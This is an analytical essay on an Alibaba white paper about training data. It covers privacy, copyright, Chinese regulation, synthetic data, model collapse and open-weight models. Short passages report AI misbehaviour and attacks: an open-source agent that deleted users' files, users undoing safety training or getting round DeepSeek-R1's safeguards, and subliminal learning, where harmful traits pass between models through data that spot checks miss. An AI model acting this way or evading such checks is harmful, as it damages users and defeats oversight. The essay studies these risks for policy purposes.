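Fu and colleagues begin their privacy argument by comparing large models with recommendation systems, which need information about their users. For personalised search, a company records what people do and turns both users and content into vectors, or lists of numbers. The system shows each user the content whose vector is closest to their own. A language model instead learns from books, code and web pages, and too much personal data can even make it worse. Reducing the amount or accuracy of personal information in the corpus would therefore hardly affect the model's performance.

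AliResearch considers the public mistaken on this point. It cites a survey by an unnamed outside organisation in which over 60 per cent of respondents chose the theft or leaking of private data as the main risk of large models.

The comparison is right about what developers need, but a corpus can also contain personal information that nobody needs. News stories and forum posts are full of names, jobs and opinions, and a biography is both world knowledge and personal information. Fu and colleagues concede that malicious users can sometimes get a model to reveal personal information despite its safeguards. The survey answer isn't clearly wrong, because a leak harms people whether or not the developer needed their data, and users also type private matters into chatbots.

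Alibaba's engineers search for personal information with keywords and regular expressions (patterns that match text of a given form), then delete or blur what they find. This works well for phone numbers and identity card numbers. It is much less likely to catch a post about a named neighbour's illness, because nothing in its form marks it as private. Fu and colleagues also suggest replacing some real records with synthetic data. They argue that using the remaining public personal data is reasonable and needs no consent.

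The law largely supports that last point, though for a different reason. China's Personal Information Protection Law already allowed reasonable processing of personal information that people have lawfully made public. Article 6 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion applies this to training. Such use generally doesn't infringe if the person has not expressly refused, but developers need consent where it would seriously affect the person's rights. Judges should consider how sensitive the information is and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains the rule by saying that training data unavoidably contains public personal information. That is a sounder basis than the white paper's emphasis on how little personal information models need.

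You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer, argues in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (2026) that the court wanted to make room for training on faces and voices but couldn't override the statute, which requires separate consent for sensitive information such as biometric data. You Yunting calls a ban on generating celebrities' faces a superficial barrier, since a model that has learned people's features can easily match them to names.

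Alibaba's later account of its own data is more cautious than the white paper. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, a disclosure statement last updated in January 2026, says the company filters training data to "reduce" personal information. The white paper described Qwen's training data as a mixture from public sources, but the statement lists public internet data, non-public data from partners, material from labelling services and paid contractors, and synthetic data. The statement doesn't mention copyright. The defence of using public information doesn't extend to the partners' non-public data, and Alibaba doesn't say what that data is or how much personal information remains after filtering.

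### Fewer limits on input, more on output

Fu and colleagues want to replace many of the rules on what may go into training (input-side rules) with rules on what a finished model may produce (output-side rules) and remedies after harm has occurred. They see the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, China's main rules for public chatbots and image generators, as a start. The draft of April 2023 required training data to contain no content that infringed intellectual property, whereas the final text of July requires developers not to infringe others' intellectual property during training.

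Under the draft, a single pirated novel among billions of pages could have put a developer in breach. Under the final text, compliance turns on whether the developer's own use infringes, which depends on the unsettled question about the Copyright Law, and there is no exception for training. Fu and colleagues complain that developers still face demands to record all personal information and obtain consent, and to find and delete material that might infringe.

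They quote Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the State Council's research office, for the general principle that access to data takes priority over settling who owns it. They would keep three red lines: national security, the protection of personal information and trade secrets. Within these limits, they argue, developers should have more freedom over inputs, and the state should handle the remaining risks through limits on output and compensation afterwards.

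Copyright is not among the red lines, so a novelist would have to wait until a model produced something infringing, while a company could keep its confidential data out of someone else's model from the start. This suits Alibaba, which holds a great deal of business data and needs other people's text. Alibaba would also spend less on licences and on checks before training.

There is a good case for the proposal even if one ignores Alibaba's interests. Li Mingxuan's point about the cost of permission applies to any developer, and most of all to small ones. If every use needed a licence, rich companies such as Alibaba could afford it more easily than a university group could. Harm is also easier to judge at the output, where a court can compare a generated picture with the original. Since nobody knows beforehand which data will prove useful, strict limits on input may exclude valuable material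 that would have harmed no one.

Lin Tao, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, reaches a similar conclusion in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. Lin recommends loose rules on input and strict rules on output (宽进严出), and would let developers of general-purpose AI keep some personal information in training data if their data management and the model's output are safe. As evidence of the downside of input rules, Lin cites research finding that European firms cut their data use by almost a quarter relative to North American firms after the EU's data protection law took effect. The research measures data use, so it doesn't show how much privacy people gained.

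Lin cites the white paper only for the statement that China has accumulated too little good Chinese text. This reading is selective, because the paper calls the general shortage unimportant and is mainly concerned with text carrying Chinese values. Lin doesn't cite it for the recommendation on entry and exit, so the resemblance doesn't show that Lin took the idea from AliResearch. Lin is also more careful about copyright, calling the status of training unclear and asking for a wider fair use rule, a definition of text and data mining, and judicial guidance.

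Authors can rarely see what a model was trained on, which makes remedies after the fact hard to use. The Supreme People's Court has partly addressed this problem. A rights holder must first show that the model produced content substantially similar to the work. A developer who denies infringement must then provide evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. This gives developers a reason to keep records of their training data. But the procedure doesn't help an author who loses work to a model that never copies a recognisable passage. It is also difficult to remove one book's influence from a trained model without retraining it.

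Defenders of rights holders also reject the argument from cost. In Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), Chinese lawyers accept that individual permissions are expensive but say that weakening copyright for this reason contradicts its purpose. The state-run China Daily published an opinion piece in September 2026 titled *Creator rights must not be erased by GenAI*. Some large buyers also appear able to pay. STAR Market Daily's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* (2026) covers reports that Apple planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on news content. But Apple would pay when Siri used an article, so the plan is weak evidence of the price of training on millions of scattered works.

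Chinese regulators still exercise control over training data. Jernite and colleagues report that the duty to file models with the authorities also shapes what developers train on. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began an enforcement campaign that included training data governance, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A general AI law could settle the copyright question. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but the government had not published an official draft when Legal 500 described the plan.

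## Industrial use, synthetic data, open models and risk

Changing the law can open archives but can't supply text that nobody has written. Much of the knowledge in a factory is in machine logs and experienced operators' heads, where it is inaccessible to a language model. Fu and colleagues want to fill this gap with synthetic data, so the white paper's chapter on synthetic data, its longest, is also the one that covers industry most.

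Fu and colleagues describe a basic method in which a developer models the distribution of real data and then samples new examples from that model. The new examples should reproduce the patterns of the real data without repeating its records. A developer can also create data without a real dataset, using expert knowledge, a simulator or a game engine. Fu and colleagues see a use for synthetic data where real records are rare (unusual diseases, extreme weather), expensive (human ratings of a chatbot's answers) or private (medical and financial files).

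### Turning factory records into text

Their main industrial example turns raw data into training text in three steps, which can be illustrated with a furnace whose sensors record temperatures and whose control system records when an operator closes a valve. First, developers convert the raw data into structured information, here a readable log of what the operator did and under which conditions. A single entry doesn't show whether closing the valve was a good idea, so developers next combine many entries with the experience of experts and a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, such as which valve feeds which chamber. The resulting piece of knowledge is a rule that states what to do at a given temperature and what benefit to expect. Finally, a large model expands the rule into varied training text.

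Nearly all the value comes from the middle step, because people who know the furnace interpret the log there. The final step adds variety but no new facts about the furnace. If the large model extends the rule to temperatures nobody has tried, it may write a fluent but wrong instruction that an engineer would have to catch. The method also doesn't address companies' reluctance to share process data, a problem Fu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere.

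Fu and colleagues want this text in pre-training because they think later fine-tuning works better on a model already trained on the subject. Few manufacturers can afford to pre-train a large model, but a manufacturer could continue training an open one, as Alibaba's researchers did with Llama 2 for Southeast Asian languages. Fu and colleagues name no factory that has used the three steps and give no results, so the example is best read as a proposal.

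Other Alibaba reports give some idea of industrial use in 2024. Gu and colleagues wrote in the Tsinghua and Alibaba draft on global AI governance that businesses mainly used large models for general tasks such as internal search, writing and code. They reported little use in core manufacturing, which needs stability and tolerates few errors. Deloitte and Alibaba Cloud describe one exception, the Guangdong robot maker Topstar (拓斯达). Its engineers used to write new code for each job. With Qwen, an employee who knows a little programming can tell a robot in one sentence to stack goods in a different shape, and the model rewrites the code. The report gives no error rate, and Alibaba Cloud sells Qwen. The case relies on Qwen's ability to write code, so it isn't evidence for synthetic process knowledge.

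### Shopping with less behavioural data

Fu and colleagues also apply synthetic data to online shopping, Alibaba's original business. An ordinary recommendation system infers what people want from their clicks and purchases. In their alternative, a generator writes personalised prompts, which developers use to tune a large model. A shopper can then ask the model for, say, a waterproof coat for a fast-growing child, which gives it more information than clicks would. After a short conversation, the model infers what the shopper needs from the meaning of the words and recommends products.

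Fu and colleagues would also use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output hardly depends on any one person's record. Formally, removing one person from the data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise, which usually makes the data less accurate. Fu and colleagues don't propose a value for ε.

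The idea is plausible, but it may replace one kind of personal data with another. A conversation can reveal a pregnancy or an illness more directly than a list of clicks. The generator also has to learn what personalised requests look like, and if it learns from behavioural records, the company still needs those records. A fair test would compare the accuracy of both systems and the amount of personal data each collects, including the conversations, but Fu and colleagues report no such test.

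### Models trained on their own output

As models produce more data, later models will learn from more of it. Fu and colleagues consider the risk that a model might train on its own output, amplify its initial biases and finally run out of control, but they reject it for two reasons. They argue that synthetic data has to be at least as safe and truthful as real data, because developers would otherwise gain nothing from it. They also argue that it usually comes from capable models with good safety mechanisms, so it is reliable for later use and won't set off a runaway loop.

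Neither argument works very well. Developers may want good data and still not get it, particularly if the faults are hard to measure. A chatbot's safety mechanisms mostly stop it from writing harmful things. They don't make its output as varied as the text it learned from, and this loss of variety causes what researchers call model collapse.

Suppose one document in a thousand describes a rare machine fault, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model generates 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions the fault is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the fault, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Over the generations, rare patterns drop out while common ones survive, even if no document is false or harmful.

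Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to fine-tune the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, quality fell only slightly. An early version had been public since May 2023, a year before the white paper.

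Few developers would throw away all their real data, so later studies looked at mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a linear regression model, the error grows with each generation if new synthetic data replaces the old data. If developers keep the real data and every later batch, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its starting level. Accumulating data also avoided collapse in experiments with language and image models.

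In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues also studied regression but found that even a synthetic share of 1 per cent can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded and still be higher than with real data alone. Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) that selecting the generated examples with a verifier can prevent the decline, even if the verifier makes mistakes.

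Fu and colleagues are therefore probably right that a runaway loop is not inevitable, but the reason is how developers handle the data. They seem to partly accept this. Just before making the safety claim, they warn that too much synthetic data in pre-training could distort a model's knowledge of the world, and they say real data still makes up most of the corpus.

Fu and colleagues expect more from synthetic data in alignment, where it can replace expensive human work. One example is Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned on instructions generated by an OpenAI model. In another method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. They quote a prediction that such techniques could make alignment cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

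The white paper's safeguards fit the research better than its argument does:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of synthetic data, which should be more accurate and reliable than ordinary real data | False or badly formed examples | Rare material that is absent from the whole set |
| A reserve set of real data, for use if evaluations or red-team attacks show something abnormal | A decline that shows up in a test | Losses that no test covers |
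| Human spot checks of generated questions and answers before alignment training | Errors visible in a single example | Patterns spread over thousands of examples |

The reserve set is the most useful of these because it preserves what the synthetic data may have lost. But Fu and colleagues treat it as a backup, while the experiments suggest that developers should keep real data in the mixture from the start.

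Spot checks can also miss traits that one model passes to another through data that looks harmless to a human reader, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, which can easily happen when a company uses one of its models to train another.

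### Safety data

Fu and colleagues also want developers to share safety datasets, which teach a model what content is unsafe and how to respond to it. These datasets have a positive externality, because everyone who uses a safer model benefits but the company that paid for the data gets only part of the gain. Companies will therefore tend to produce too little of this data unless they share the cost. The areas Fu and colleagues name are gender, occupation, race and accessibility. These matter for a public chatbot but have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, where publishing detailed examples could help an attacker.

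Fu and colleagues advise labelling some harmful samples instead of deleting them all. This makes sense for fraud or abuse, where real examples are rare, and when the developer hosts the model and can filter its inputs and outputs.

Training a model not to use harmful knowledge is riskier if anyone can download the model, because the knowledge remains in the parameters and a user can try to undo that training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested deletion by removing text related to biological threats before pre-training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Deletion therefore looks like the better choice for the most dangerous subjects if the developer plans to release the weights.

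### Loss of control and misuse

Fu and colleagues use 失控 (a model going out of control) to mean the feedback loop in training. The Tsinghua–Alibaba draft uses the same word for a much larger problem. Gu and colleagues call preventing loss of control and misuse the core international issue for frontier AI, and say countries agree that the potential risk to all of humanity is huge.

The draft defines loss of control as the result of technical defects in how people develop, design, deploy or use AI. It warns that the danger grows when people connect models they don't fully understand to the physical world, for example in cars and robots. The consequences could be catastrophic and impossible to predict or trace. On misuse, the draft focuses mainly on military applications and on terrorists and extremists. A system that deliberately deceives its developers fits the definition of loss of control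 less well than a defective robot does, but the draft mentions deception as one of the red lines that leading experts have proposed.

In another Alibaba report, Deloitte and Alibaba Cloud treat AI's entry into industrial control as the sign that it has really arrived in manufacturing. They describe an experiment in which a person types a sentence into DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, and a Qwen model remotely directs a robot that stacks boxes. Gu and colleagues warn about this kind of connection, although this robot is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

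The draft's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Gu and colleagues propose an international scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with channels for sharing information about risks and coordinating in emergencies. They don't propose a level of capability at which a developer would have to stop. They ask for patience and warn governments against treating possible risks as present ones. Finally, they argue that unknown risks come from development and only development can solve them, and conclude that not developing is the greatest risk.

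That reasoning is fair for false answers and deepfakes, where people can see the damage, improve the technology and try again. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody can predict or trace, because there may be no second attempt. Gu and colleagues could reply that researchers need advanced models to study them. That supports building models under tight control, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be more dangerous.

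The message accompanying the December 2024 report by Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute was more practical. According to Liu, Alibaba vice-president Qian Lei spoke at a seminar about making large models more controllable and reducing the risks of applying them. Alibaba's measures were to make the models themselves safer and to add protection around them. This focus is closer to product safety than to the global dangers in the draft.

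Alibaba also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) that month, along with Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others. The signatories promised to set up risk teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and support safety research. The commitments are self-regulation, so they depend largely on the companies' willingness to keep them.

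### The case for open weights

The fullest arguments for open-weight models come from parts of Alibaba other than AliResearch. *Why Open Weight?*, a statement on Alibaba's website, starts with cost. Small organisations can rarely afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, but they can adapt one that Alibaba has already paid to train. Alibaba releases many models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell them without a fee if they keep the copyright notices and state their changes. A hospital can also fine-tune such a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. For a factory with process data to protect, this may be the most convincing reason.

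Dai and colleagues, writing for ModelScope, go further and call open source the best way to raise safety standards across the industry. They argue that nobody can foresee every fault in a large model, so thousands of developers should test it in different settings and share what they learn. ModelScope also puts into practice the sharing that Fu and colleagues had asked for. It distributes safety datasets, evaluation tools and guardrail models, which check another model's inputs and outputs.

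The evidence Dai and colleagues give is mixed. Many outside teams tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release. Some found ways to get around its safeguards, which is easier to do with access to the weights. But Dai and colleagues also cite a DeepSeek database that the security company Wiz found exposing sensitive information. That was a fault in DeepSeek's online systems, and Wiz could have found it even if the model had been closed. Their other example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that accidentally deleted users' files and gave attackers ways to take over their computers. Its developers released updates quickly, but only after many people had installed it.

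In Dai and colleagues' survey of more than 10,000 users, nearly 54 per cent chose trust as a core value of deep open source, but only 6.9 per cent said they built applications for safety governance. People who build other things can still report faults, so the second figure doesn't measure how many test for safety. But it suggests that a large community won't automatically have many people working on safety.

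The strongest objection to open models is that a company can't recall downloaded copies after a fault is found, whereas it can fix a model on its own servers for everyone at once. A malicious user also has no reason to install a safer version. Dai and colleagues report more than a billion downloads of Qwen models and over 200,000 derivatives. They rightly present these figures as a sign of success, but Alibaba has little control over those copies once they are released.

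Supporters of open weights can answer that holding back one model achieves little if a similar one is already available. This is a good answer for most releases, but not for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, when the decision matters most.

Alibaba accepts part of the objection. It offers its most capable models only through its own tools and a paid interface, and says this is for safety because it can monitor use in real time, enforce rules and respond quickly to new threats. The policy also protects revenue, so it isn't clear how much of the decision is about safety. It differs from Ye Jieping's July 2025 description of Qwen as fully open, which followed a reminder that the company had promised to open its core models, according to Li (2025) in *【2025WAIC】阿里云叶杰平:承诺将核心模型开源开放*.

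In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to embrace open-source AI, which he called a "historic opportunity", according to Communicate Online's *Two AI futures emerge as China champions open models*. He warned that unequal access to digital infrastructure could create new injustices. At the time, China and the United States were taking retaliatory cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Xi's appeal is consistent with the arguments of Gu, Dai and their colleagues about access for developing countries, but it is not evidence that they influenced him.
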